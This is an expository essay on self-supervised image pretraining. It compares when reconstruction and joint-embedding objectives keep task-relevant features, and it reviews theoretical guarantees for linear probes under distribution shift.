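In a collection of animal photographs, lighting and background may vary more than the animal does. An encoder with limited capacity has to drop some of this variation, and pretraining objectives differ in what they drop. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when reconstruction and joint embedding each keep the relevant part, for encoders simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, reconstruction is the safer choice when irrelevant variation is weak, and joint embedding is safer when it is strong.

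### A linear model of signal and noise

An input is a vector of $d$ numbers, and its variation splits into $d$ perpendicular directions. Variation along $k$ of these, the signal directions, matters for the later task, while variation along the other $d-k$, the noise directions, does not. "Noise" here includes even a perfectly sharp background, which is part of the image and so appears in every view of it.

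Each view is the image plus two random vectors. The first stands for ordinary augmentation. The second is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the image's own noise, multiplied by a number $\alpha$. This number measures how well the augmentation is aligned with the irrelevant variation. At $\alpha = 0$ only the ordinary augmentation remains, and at $\alpha = 1$ each view gets new noise as strong as the noise already in the image.

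The encoder is a matrix that turns the $d$ numbers into $k$. For reconstruction, Van Assel and colleagues train an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ to recover the image $x$ from an altered view $\tau(x)$. For joint embedding, they train an encoder $W$ to give two views the same output:

$$\min_{E,D}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - DE\,\tau(x)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \min_W\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\tau_1(x) - W\tau_2(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to }\ \mathbb{E}\,[W\tau(x)\,(W\tau(x))^\top] = I_k$$

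The constraint on the right forces the $k$ outputs to vary and be uncorrelated, which rules out collapse much as VICReg's two penalties do.

Both problems have closed-form solutions. Write $C$ for the covariance of the images and $\Sigma$ for the covariance that the augmentation adds. Averaging over the augmentation turns the reconstruction loss into the error on unaltered images plus a penalty on using directions that the augmentation disturbs. The best encoder that fits through $k$ outputs then comes from a singular value decomposition:

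$$C\,(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2} = R\,\Phi P^\top, \qquad E^\star = T P_k^\top (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

For joint embedding, the constraint fixes the total variance of the outputs, so making two views agree is the same as maximising the part of that variance that comes from the images. This gives an eigenvalue problem:

$$(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,C\,(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2} = Q\,\Omega\, Q^\top, \qquad W^\star = U Q_k^\top (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

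$T$ is any invertible matrix and $U$ any rotation, and the subscript $k$ means the first $k$ columns. In both cases, the encoder keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores. Van Assel and colleagues assume that the signal, the noise and the augmentation all line up with the same set of directions, so each direction's score depends only on its own variance $v$ across images and the variance $a$ that the augmentation adds to it:

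$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of a view's variance that comes from the image rather than from the augmentation. The reconstruction score is the direction's standard deviation, $\sqrt{v}$, multiplied by the square root of that share. For the same share, a stronger direction therefore scores higher only under reconstruction.

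The encoder is as good as one trained on noise-free data if every noise direction scores below every signal direction. Let $\eta$ be the lowest reconstruction score of any signal direction and $\delta$ the lowest joint-embedding score. Take a noise direction with variance $g$, to which ordinary augmentation adds variance $t$, so that the augmentation adds $t + \alpha^2 g$ in total. With unlimited data, the two conditions are

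$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{t + (1+\alpha^2)g}} < \eta \ \iff\ \alpha^2 > \frac{g}{\eta^2} - \frac{t}{g} - 1$$

$$\frac{g}{t + (1+\alpha^2)g} < \delta \ \iff\ \alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{t}{g}$$

and each has to hold for all the noise directions. The threshold for reconstruction keeps growing as the noise gets stronger. The threshold for joint embedding never exceeds $(1-\delta)/\delta$, however strong the noise is.

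### One case with numbers

Suppose there is one signal direction with variance 4, and ordinary augmentation adds variance 1 to it and nothing to the noise. The signal's reconstruction score is $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.79$, so $\eta^2 = 3.2$, and its joint-embedding score is $\delta = 4/5$. The alignment that each objective needs is then:

| Noise variance | Reconstruction needs $\alpha$ above | Joint embedding needs $\alpha$ above |
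|---|---|---|
| 1 | no alignment needed | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

When the noise is weak, reconstruction works without help from augmentation because the signal is larger than the noise. Joint embedding fails in this case unless the augmentation is aligned with the noise. At $\alpha = 0$, the augmentation leaves the noise unchanged, so two views of an image agree on it perfectly. The noise therefore scores higher than the signal (1 versus 0.8). The colour shortcut in SimCLR is the same kind of failure. When the noise variance is 100, however, reconstruction needs an augmentation that adds about 30 times that variance.

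The two requirements cross at a noise variance of $\eta^2/\delta$. With one signal direction, this equals the signal's variance, here 4, so the choice depends on whether the irrelevant variation is stronger than the relevant variation. Van Assel and colleagues prove that reconstruction needs less alignment if every noise direction has variance below $\eta^2/\delta$, and that joint embedding needs less if every noise direction has variance above it. If some are below and some above, their result doesn't determine which needs less.

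They also checked the formulas on small datasets. In one test, they compressed each image of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers and appended 50 numbers of synthetic noise. Reconstruction worked with almost any augmentation when the noise was weak but failed when it was strong. Joint embedding needed some minimum alignment in both cases, but the strength of the noise barely affected it. The results followed the same pattern on images of clothing, Japanese characters, and gene-expression measurements from single cells.

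In practice, engineers don't know in advance which directions in the data are noise. Van Assel and colleagues conclude that joint embedding is the more reliable default for real data, arguing that strong noise does more damage than weak noise. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about which error is worse. In the weak-noise rows of the table, joint embedding would still be the wrong choice unless the augmentations happened to be suitable.

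### Why more unlabelled images do not help

The thresholds above already assume unlimited data, so collecting more images can't lower them. More images give a more precise estimate of how much the background varies, but no evidence that the background is irrelevant.

Labels provide that evidence. In the same model, a supervised linear classifier puts the following weights on the noise directions:

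$$V_{\text{noise}} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,Y^\top N\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}N^\top N + \Theta + \alpha^2\Gamma\Big)^{-1}$$

where $N$ holds the noise in the $n$ training images, $Y$ their labels, $\Gamma$ the covariance of the noise and $\Theta$ that of the ordinary augmentation. The factor $\frac{1}{n}Y^\top N$ measures how far the labels go along with the noise. In a small dataset some of this happens by chance, for example if most of the dogs were photographed on grass. If the noise is truly unrelated to the label, the factor shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, for any $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ also drives the weights to zero, at any sample size.

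Labels used only to train a linear probe cannot have this effect, because the probe receives only the encoder's $k$ outputs. If a noise direction takes up one of those outputs, the signal it displaced is unavailable to the probe.

Van Assel and colleagues found a similar difference in deep networks. They trained SimCLR and a supervised network on degraded copies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, using the same augmentations for both. As fog or frost got worse, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall by half, from about 80% to 40%.

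They then added the same kind of degradation to the augmentations, which corresponds to raising $\alpha$. For VICReg on heavily fogged images, mild fog in the augmentations raised accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9%. Matching the augmentation to the degradation helped SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of type and strength. In smaller sets, it helped VICReg in 85% of combinations and BYOL in 60%. It didn't help SimCLR with spatter or changes in brightness. The strength did not need to match closely, so someone who knows the main nuisance in their data, such as a scanner artefact, should probably try adding a mild version of it to the augmentations before switching objectives. The experiment didn't include a reconstruction method, so it didn't test the prediction for MAE.

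### The corruption test

Van Assel and colleagues compared the two families on larger images using the corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that degrades photographs at five levels of severity. They applied one fixed corruption to each training image, pretrained on the degraded images for 500 passes and trained a linear probe on the frozen encoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent at severities 1 and 5. The last column gives the fall between them as a percentage of the severity-1 accuracy, averaged over the three corruptions.

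| Method | Encoder | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

BYOL used a convolutional network, while DINO and MAE used a vision transformer, so the gap between BYOL and MAE mixes the effects of objective and architecture. Comparing DINO with MAE is fairer, and MAE still lost more than twice as much as DINO.

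Even that comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The experiment has no results on clean images, and MAE is behind even at severity 1, so it tests only the strong-noise half of the prediction and does not show reconstruction doing better. DINO's and BYOL's usual augmentations also include blurring, which probably gave them some alignment with zoom blur that MAE lacked. Linear probes also tend to undervalue masked models. Finally, the encoders were pretrained on corrupted images, so the experiment does not test how models trained on clean photographs transfer to shifted ones.

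### Which pixel variation matters for recognition

Whether photographs fall on the strong-noise side is something one can measure. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, did so by sorting the directions of pixel space by how much the images vary along them. They then filtered every image in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, before training an ordinary supervised network on it. With only the strongest directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% test accuracy. With only the weakest directions, which explain 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap a little, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

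This almost directly measures the problem with a pixel loss, which gives priority to the strongest directions. Each weak direction isn't necessarily more informative than each strong one. The variance of natural images falls off very quickly, so the weakest 20% of it is spread over far more directions than the strongest 90%, and the network trained on the weakest 20% had many more directions to draw on. But the loss depends on the amount of variance rather than the number of directions, so an encoder with few outputs would still use them for the strongest directions, which are less useful as a set.

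The result depends on the data. For images without a background, such as handwritten digits, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification mostly need the same directions, even when the encoder's output is only 20% as large as the input. The mismatch grew with busier backgrounds, more categories and higher resolution. They measured this mismatch with a formula that needs only the pixels and some labels, and gives the share of the label structure that lies in the top $k$ pixel directions. The formula looks like a quick way for someone with a few thousand labelled target images to guess which side of the crossing point the data are on, though nobody seems to have tested it for choosing between objectives.

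Training time also matters. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, learns the strong directions first and the weak ones exponentially more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun think this is why MAE's accuracy on ImageNet is still rising after 1,600 passes over the data, long after its reconstructions look good. They also found that reconstruction error is a poor guide to feature quality, so a lower error is not a good reason to prefer one checkpoint to another. Adding a classification loss to an autoencoder greatly improved its features without changing its reconstruction error, and at a given error, accuracy on a ten-category subset of ImageNet ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

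They also show that the right kind of alteration can reduce the mismatch. In their linear analysis, masking helped on CIFAR-100, where the mismatch was large, and mostly hurt on images of Arabic digits, where it was already small. Adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction had no effect on any task. This follows from the scores in Van Assel and colleagues' model. If $a$ is the same in every direction, $v/\sqrt{v+a}$ still rises with $v$, so the ranking by variance doesn't change. The same is true of $v/(v+a)$, so joint embedding also ranks directions by variance when its augmentation is equally strong in every direction. It tolerates strong noise only if the augmentation disturbs the noise more than the signal, relative to the strength of each.

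Balestriero and LeCun's results show a tendency of pixel losses, not a limit on their performance, since Pixio, a newer model trained to restore pixels, is competitive with DINOv3 on several tasks.

### Latent prediction and noisy features

Van Assel and colleagues' joint-embedding model has no predictor or teacher, so it doesn't describe latent prediction. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) analysed latent prediction in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family that includes I-JEPA). They also used linear networks, but with several layers, and they studied the course of training as well as its end point.

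Call the visible part of the data $x$ and the part to predict $y$. Each feature has two numbers. One is the covariance $\lambda$, which says how strongly the feature varies together in $x$ and $y$. The other is the regression coefficient $\rho = \lambda/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance in $x$. It says how much of the feature's value in $x$ carries over to $y$. A strong but noisy feature has a high $\lambda$ and a low $\rho$. For an encoder with $L$ layers, the weight $w$ that the encoder puts on a feature changes during training as

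$$\text{latent prediction: } \dot w = \lambda\, w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3 \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \dot w = \lambda\, w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3$$

Setting the change to zero gives the final weights, $\rho^{L}$ for latent prediction and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction. In a five-layer encoder, a clean feature with $\rho = 0.9$ and a noisy one with $\rho = 0.5$ have final weights of 0.92 and 0.56 under reconstruction. Under latent prediction the weights are 0.59 and 0.03, so the noisy feature almost disappears.

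The two objectives also learn features in different orders. Reconstruction learns them in order of $\lambda$. Latent prediction also orders them mainly by $\lambda$ if the initial weights are extremely small, but among features with equal $\lambda$ it learns those with higher $\rho$ first, and this preference strengthens with depth. When Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer networks on data where the $\lambda$ and $\rho$ orders conflicted, latent prediction learned the features in the reverse order of reconstruction. If training stops early, the two objectives could therefore produce encoders with quite different features.

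Their video example shows which kind of noise this removes. The network predicts the next frame from the current one, and the video is a sum of patterns, each of which varies in brightness over time and has random noise on top. For a pattern of strength $\lVert v\rVert^2$ with noise variance $\sigma_a^2$, whose brightness has correlation $\gamma$ from one frame to the next,

$$\lambda = \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}$$

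Latent prediction suppresses noise that is new in every frame, because such noise lowers $\rho$. It keeps a watermark or a fixed background, which is the same in every frame and has $\rho$ close to 1. Littwin and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may make latent prediction vulnerable to spurious or slowly changing features. This agrees with Van Assel and colleagues' result for joint embedding, where the noise is also the same in both views until $\alpha$ is large enough to make it differ. In both models, strong irrelevant variation is a problem mainly when the views share it.

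### What the linear setting leaves out

Real nuisances don't occupy directions separate from the signal. Fog changes the same pixels that show the animal, so an augmentation strong enough to remove the fog can also destroy information about the animal. Van Assel and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that this is why adding spatter to the augmentations didn't help. Littwin and colleagues similarly expect real data to depart significantly from their assumption that the same set of directions describes both the variance of $x$ and its covariance with $y$.

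The linear encoder also has exactly as many outputs as there are signal directions. A vision transformer has hundreds of outputs per patch and may have room for both signal and noise. If it does, a probe with enough labels can separate the two. Balestriero and LeCun make this point about large autoencoders, which eventually learn the useful weak directions. Strong noise probably does less harm to a large encoder trained for a long time than the thresholds suggest, though no experiment here measures how much less.

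The closed forms describe the best solution, not whether training reaches it. Van Assel and colleagues impose the constraint that prevents collapse, whereas BYOL and I-JEPA have to avoid collapse through their training dynamics. In *Drive vs. Decay*, de Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analysed latent prediction near the collapsed state. They found that a direction starts to grow if the product of two ratios exceeds 1. The first is how much of the direction survives from the full input to the masked view, relative to its variance in that view. The second depends on the predictor's weights and is higher when they start smaller. They confirmed this boundary in more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data. A latent-prediction model can therefore lose a useful signal direction because its predictor is badly scaled, regardless of how strong the noise is.

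The linear model can also represent little of the effect of mask shape, which is strong in I-JEPA, because masking could enter only through a covariance. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, pretrained small vision transformers on a 100-category subset of ImageNet with either pixel targets or I-JEPA's latent targets, using the same masks for both. With patches hidden at random, linear-probe accuracy was 55.1% for the pixel model and 40.8% for the latent model. With four large blocks hidden, it was 59.8% and 64.3%. Across eight mask shapes that hid the same area, accuracy varied by about 7 points for pixel targets and 25 for latent ones. When they froze the network that supplies the latent targets, the gap between random and block masks shrank from 19 points to 1.5. They infer that, under scattered masks, a target encoder that keeps changing can settle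 on features that are easy to predict. The closed-form solutions don't include this feedback between the two encoders.

A more basic limit is that the model fixes in advance which directions are signal, and a new task can change that. Colour, for example, may be irrelevant to one task but matter for grading fruit. If the task stays the same and only the irrelevant directions shift, as when a new hospital stains its slides differently, an encoder that puts no weight on those directions gives the same output. The model also treats signal as varying smoothly along a few directions and does not include classes, unlike the guarantees for linear probes that rely on overlap between augmented copies of different images.

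## What theory guarantees for a linear probe, and when it fails

Pretraining without labels can help a later classifier if the pretrained model already groups images by class. A linear probe then needs only enough labels to identify each group's class. Several theorems use this idea to bound the probe's error. They differ mainly in what they assume connects two images of the same class, and that assumption often fails when the target data is shifted.

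### Latent classes

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, took the groups as given. Each latent class $c$, such as "dog", has its own distribution $D_c$ over images. A positive pair $(x, x^+)$ consists of two independent draws from one class, and a negative $x^-$ is a draw from a class picked at random. With one negative, the contrastive loss is

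$$L_{\text{un}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top (f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the hinge or logistic loss, which is high when $x$ is more similar to the negative than to its partner. The theorem concerns a very simple linear classifier. It averages the representations of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average has the larger inner product with it. Over pairs of different classes, the average loss of this classifier satisfies

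$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \le \frac{L_{\text{un}}(f) - \tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that two random draws give the same class. The proof is short. In the contrastive loss, the single images $x^+$ and $x^-$ play the part of the class averages. Because $\ell$ is convex, putting the averages in their place can only lower the expected loss. When the negative happens to come from $x$'s own class, the expected loss is at least 1, and subtracting $\tau$ accounts for those cases.

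With 100 equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.01, so a contrastive loss of 0.2 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.192. Since $\ell$ is at least 1 on every mistake, the classifier confuses two random classes at most 19.2% of the time.

Arora and colleagues tested the framework on CIFAR-100, using the labels to form positive pairs from images of the same class. A classifier built from class averages separated two classes with 92.0% accuracy on the contrastive features, against 95.9% on features from supervised training. The theorem doesn't cover choosing among all 100 classes at once, and a linear classifier on the contrastive features reached only 36.9% on that task. They also found that adding negatives stopped helping after a point, and they give examples in which extra negatives do harm because more of them belong to the image's own class.

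A shifted target breaks the assumption that the later task uses the same $D_c$ as the unlabelled data. For example, drawings of dogs come from a different distribution than photographs of dogs. Real contrastive training violates the framework's independence assumption even without a shift, because two crops of one photograph share the animal, the lighting and the background, which makes them far from independent draws of "dog".

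### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, dropped the independence assumption. They describe the data as a graph whose nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image in the population, not only from the training images. The edge between views $x$ and $x'$ has a weight equal to the probability of drawing both from one image:

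$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big]$$

Here $\bar x$ is a random unaltered image and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$.

In a small example, augmentation turns each of four photographs, two of bulldogs and two of cats, into one of two views with equal probability. The first bulldog photograph gives either the whole dog or a patch of fawn fur. The second gives either an identical patch of fur or a head. An edge joins two views if the same photograph can give both, so the fur is joined to the whole dog and to the head, although no photograph gives both the whole dog and the head. The cat photographs form a similar chain through a patch of grey fur. No edge joins the two chains, so the graph has two clusters.

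HaoChen and colleagues train an encoder $f$ with $k$ outputs on the spectral contrastive loss,

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are now two views of one image and $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn image. In the example with $k=2$, one minimiser gives every dog view the vector $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and every cat view $(0, \sqrt2)$, for a loss of $-2$. A collapsed encoder can't get below $-1$. The whole dog and the head get the same representation because each has to agree with the fur.

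In general, minimising this loss amounts to factorising the normalised adjacency matrix $\bar A$, whose entries are $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight of the edges at $x$. The best $k$ outputs are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\bar A$, up to a rescaling that does not affect a linear probe. Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors to find a graph's main clusters.

The error bound contains two properties of the graph. One is $\alpha$, the error rate of the best possible classifier that has to name an image's class from a single view. The other is $\rho_i$, which measures how hard it is to cut the graph into $i$ parts. For a given cut, compute the share of each part's edge weight that leaves the part, and note the largest share. $\rho_i$ is the smallest value that any cut into $i$ parts can achieve. In the example $\rho_2 = 0$, because separating dogs from cats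 cuts nothing, and $\rho_3 = 1/2$, because a third part has to come from breaking up a chain. If $k$ is at least twice the number of classes, and the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, the error rate $\mathcal{E}$ of the best linear probe satisfies

$$\mathcal{E} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is small, two views of one image almost always have the same label, so the labels hardly change along the edges of the graph. Labels like this are almost entirely a combination of the top eigenvectors of $\bar A$. The best linear function of the $k$ outputs therefore reproduces them with a mean squared error of at most $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is 1 minus the $(k+1)$-th largest eigenvalue of $\bar A$. A standard inequality bounds $\lambda_{k+1}$ from below by roughly $\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2$.

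$\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, so the bound doesn't predict an actual accuracy, but it does give a reason why pretraining saves labels. In the finite-data version, the number of unlabelled images needed depends on the encoder's complexity, while the number of labelled images depends only on quantities such as $k$ and the number of classes. The classes can also be coarser than the clusters, so a probe can still learn "dog" if every breed forms its own cluster.

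A new task can have a large $\alpha$, which makes the bound useless however well the encoder performs on ImageNet. This happens, for example, when the augmentations distort colour and the task is to grade fruit by colour.

Shifted inputs break a different assumption, that the test images come from the population that defines the graph. Even if the population includes the shifted images, they may be disconnected from the rest of the graph. If no sketch shares a view with a photograph, sketches form their own clusters, and an encoder with enough outputs makes their representations perpendicular to those of photographs. A classifier built from the class averages of photographs then gives every sketch a score of zero for every class, so its accuracy on sketches is no better than chance.

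### How much connection a shifted target needs

A weak link between the domains can be enough for a linear probe to transfer. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a graph of four nodes: clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo and butterfly photo. Pretraining uses all four without labels, and the probe gets labels only for the sketches. An augmentation leaves class and domain unchanged with probability $s$, changes only the domain with probability $d$, only the class with probability $c$, and both with probability $b$. For example, colour distortion can make photographs and drawings harder to tell apart, and a tiny crop can make the object hard to identify.

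The table gives the signs of the graph's four eigenvectors at each node, in the order above, and their eigenvalues in $\bar A$ for two illustrative choices of the probabilities.

| Eigenvector | Signs | Eigenvalue | $s=0.6,\ d=0.2,$ $c=0.15,\ b=0.05$ | $s=0.6,\ d=0.05,$ $c=0.2,\ b=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | $(s+d+c+b)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Class | + − + − | $(s+d-c-b)^2$ | 0.36 | 0.09 |
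| Domain | + + − − | $(s-d+c-b)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Mixed | + − − + | $(s-d-c+b)^2$ | 0.09 | 0.25 |

An encoder with three outputs keeps the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With the probabilities in the fourth column, it drops the mixed eigenvector. The two sketches then differ only along the class eigenvector, so a classifier trained on them uses that direction and labels both photos correctly. With the probabilities in the last column, the encoder drops the class eigenvector instead. The sketches then differ only along the mixed eigenvector, whose sign for each class is reversed in photos, so the classifier labels both photos incorrectly.

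The probe succeeds when $s$ exceeds both $d$ and $c$, and both of those exceed $b$. Shen and colleagues extend the result to a random graph with many classes, where the target error falls in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ images of each class in each domain. In that setting, a linear classifier can also tell the domains apart almost perfectly. The encoder therefore only has to represent class and domain in different directions, and doesn't have to represent photos and sketches the same way.

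Their experiments fit this. They pretrained with SwAV, a joint-embedding method that uses many crops of each image, on unlabelled images from two domains, then fine-tuned on the labels of one and tested on the other. Averaged over 12 pairs of domains from the DomainNet benchmark, SwAV's target accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 37.7% for supervised training on the labelled domain with the same augmentations and 45.8% for DANN, a method that trains the encoder to hide the domain. A classifier could still identify the domain from SwAV's features with about 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN's. Adding unlabelled images from further related domains raised SwAV's accuracy to 51.7%.

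Testing the condition itself is harder because nobody can list all possible views. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the augmented images of two groups apart and used its error as an estimate of their overlap. On DomainNet, the error was 27.4% for groups that differ only in domain, 32.9% for groups that differ only in class and 25.1% for groups that differ in both, so the condition held by a narrow margin. These figures probably overstate the overlap, because each classifier learned from few images. With CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, the errors fell to 4.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%, and the ordering required by the theory was clearer.

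Ratios of these estimates accounted for most of the variation in SwAV's target accuracy across the 12 pairs ($R^2 = 0.78$). This is moderate evidence, since the fit used two exponents and only 12 points. An experiment on Living-17, a benchmark built from ImageNet, is more convincing because it changed the connections. Pretraining only on images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removes the images that link the domains, gave consistently lower target accuracy than pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

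The four-node calculation depends on the symmetry of the graph. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, proved a version without it, and with a weaker condition. Let $a$ be the largest share of any view's edge weight that leaves its own cluster, and let $e$ be the smallest share that any target view sends to the source cluster of its own class. They need $e$ to be at least about $8a^2$, and also at least about 8 times the share that any target view sends to a wrong source class. If $a$ is 5%, it is enough for each target view to send 2% of its weight to the right source class and no more than 0.25% to any wrong one. Sketched dogs can be far more strongly connected to sketched cats than to photographed dogs, as long as they are more connected to photographed dogs than to photographed cats. The bound on the target error for $r$ classes is

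$$\mathcal{E}_T \lesssim \frac{r}{a^2 g^4}\,\exp\!\left(-\Omega\!\left(\frac{e\,g^2}{a^2}\right)\right)$$

where $g$ measures how well each cluster holds together internally and $\Omega$ hides a constant.

The theorem applies to a particular linear head, not to the usual trained probe. The score for class $i$ is $f(x)^\top \Sigma^{t-1} b_i$, where $b_i$ is the average representation of that class in the source, $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the representations on unlabelled data, and $t$ is a small integer. For a target view, this score is roughly the probability that a random walk of $t$ steps along the graph's edges ends in the source cluster of class $i$. A few steps average out noise in the graph, but after too many, the endpoint no longer depends on where the walk began. On Living-17, an ordinary probe trained on the source scored 54.7% on the target, and the new head scored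 67.4% with $t=1$ and 72.0% with $t=2$. On the source, the head with $t=1$ was less accurate than the ordinary probe. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe with the best source accuracy transfers best.

These results don't cover a target if pretraining included no unlabelled images like it, which someone using a ready-made model often can't check. They also don't cover a target that the augmentations link to the wrong classes or to nothing. The augmentations probably link slides from a new hospital to the right classes if colour distortion can turn one laboratory's stain into another's, but they may not if the slides differ in a property that no augmentation changes, such as tissue thickness.

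### What masking connects

MAE has no positive pairs, but masking creates them indirectly. Suppose that the visible parts of two different images can both go with the same hidden part. The network has to restore the same pixels from both, so it has to give them similar outputs. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, made this precise:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} \ge -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const}$$

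where $h$ is the encoder followed by the decoder, $x_1$ and $x_1^+$ are visible parts that share a hidden part, and $\varepsilon$ is the error with which the architecture can reproduce an unmasked input. A low reconstruction loss therefore implies that such pairs agree.

Agreement alone doesn't guarantee useful features. MAE's fixed pixel targets prevent complete collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found that its effective rank, a smooth count of the directions its representations use, falls during training. They created U-MAE by adding the second term of the spectral contrastive loss to MAE. Their bound on the probe's error applies to U-MAE, not plain MAE, and grows with the U-MAE loss, with $\varepsilon$, and with the probability $\alpha$ that masking changes an image's apparent class. In their ImageNet runs of 200 passes, the extra term raised the linear-probe accuracy of a base-size vision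 transformer from 55.4% to 58.5% and left fine-tuned accuracy almost unchanged (82.9% and 83.0%).

The theory also gives a reason for hiding so much of the image. Hiding more can remove the details that distinguish two cars and leave only their similar tyres, which connects images of the same class. Hiding too much leaves fragments that could belong to anything, which also connects images of different classes. Zhang and colleagues measured the average pixel distance between masked images of the same class and divided it by the average distance between masked images of different classes. This ratio was lowest with 70% of the image hidden, close to MAE's 75%. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related conclusion from a different model, in which a hierarchy of latent variables generates the images. Masking ratio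 and patch size determine which of those variables MAE recovers.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee can fail on a new task because $\alpha$ depends on the task. Hiding 75% of an image's patches usually leaves a car recognisable, but it may remove all trace of a small lesion that determines a scan's label. Like the contrastive bounds, the guarantee also requires the test images to come from the pretraining population.

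In *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022) analyse the training of a small convolutional encoder. In their data model, each class has two distinguishing features, as a car might have its wheels and its front. Most images show both, but a fraction $\mu$ shows mainly one. Supervised training from scratch tends to learn only one feature per class, because that is enough for most training images. It then misclassifies nearly all the images that show mainly the other feature, which are about half of the fraction $\mu$, so its error is about 10% when $\mu = 20\%$. Masked pretraining provably learns both features, and after fine-tuning the error is close to zero.

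Their proof assumes that pretraining and downstream images come from the same distribution. If the target has the same features in different proportions, such as more cars seen only from the front, they argue that a similar proof works. Pretraining would then help more, since the supervised error grows with $\mu$. If the target has features absent from the pretraining data, they argue informally that unused parts of the encoder can learn them during fine-tuning, which a linear probe can't do. Their transfer experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't isolate the effect. A ResNet-50 with masked pretraining and fine-tuning reached 91.1% on the VOC07 classification task, compared with 87.5% for a supervised one.

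### The architecture objection

None of the graph bounds depends much on the encoder's architecture. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that such bounds can't explain why contrastive learning works. In their main example, each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the label depends only on the first few. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies the rest, which are irrelevant to the label, by a random number between 0 and 1. This preserves every sign, so views of two different inputs never coincide. Each input is therefore its own cluster, and unless the encoder has an enormous number of outputs, $\rho$ is zero and the bound gives no information.

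| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50% (guessing) |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the worst contrastive loss and by far the best accuracy of the three trained encoders. A linear function cannot recover the signs, so it can give two views similar outputs only by putting little weight on the numbers that augmentation shrinks. A more flexible network can recover the signs and then match views by any of the numbers, relevant or not. The 2021 theorem of HaoChen and colleagues assumes that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, but the linear encoder does well here because it cannot represent one.

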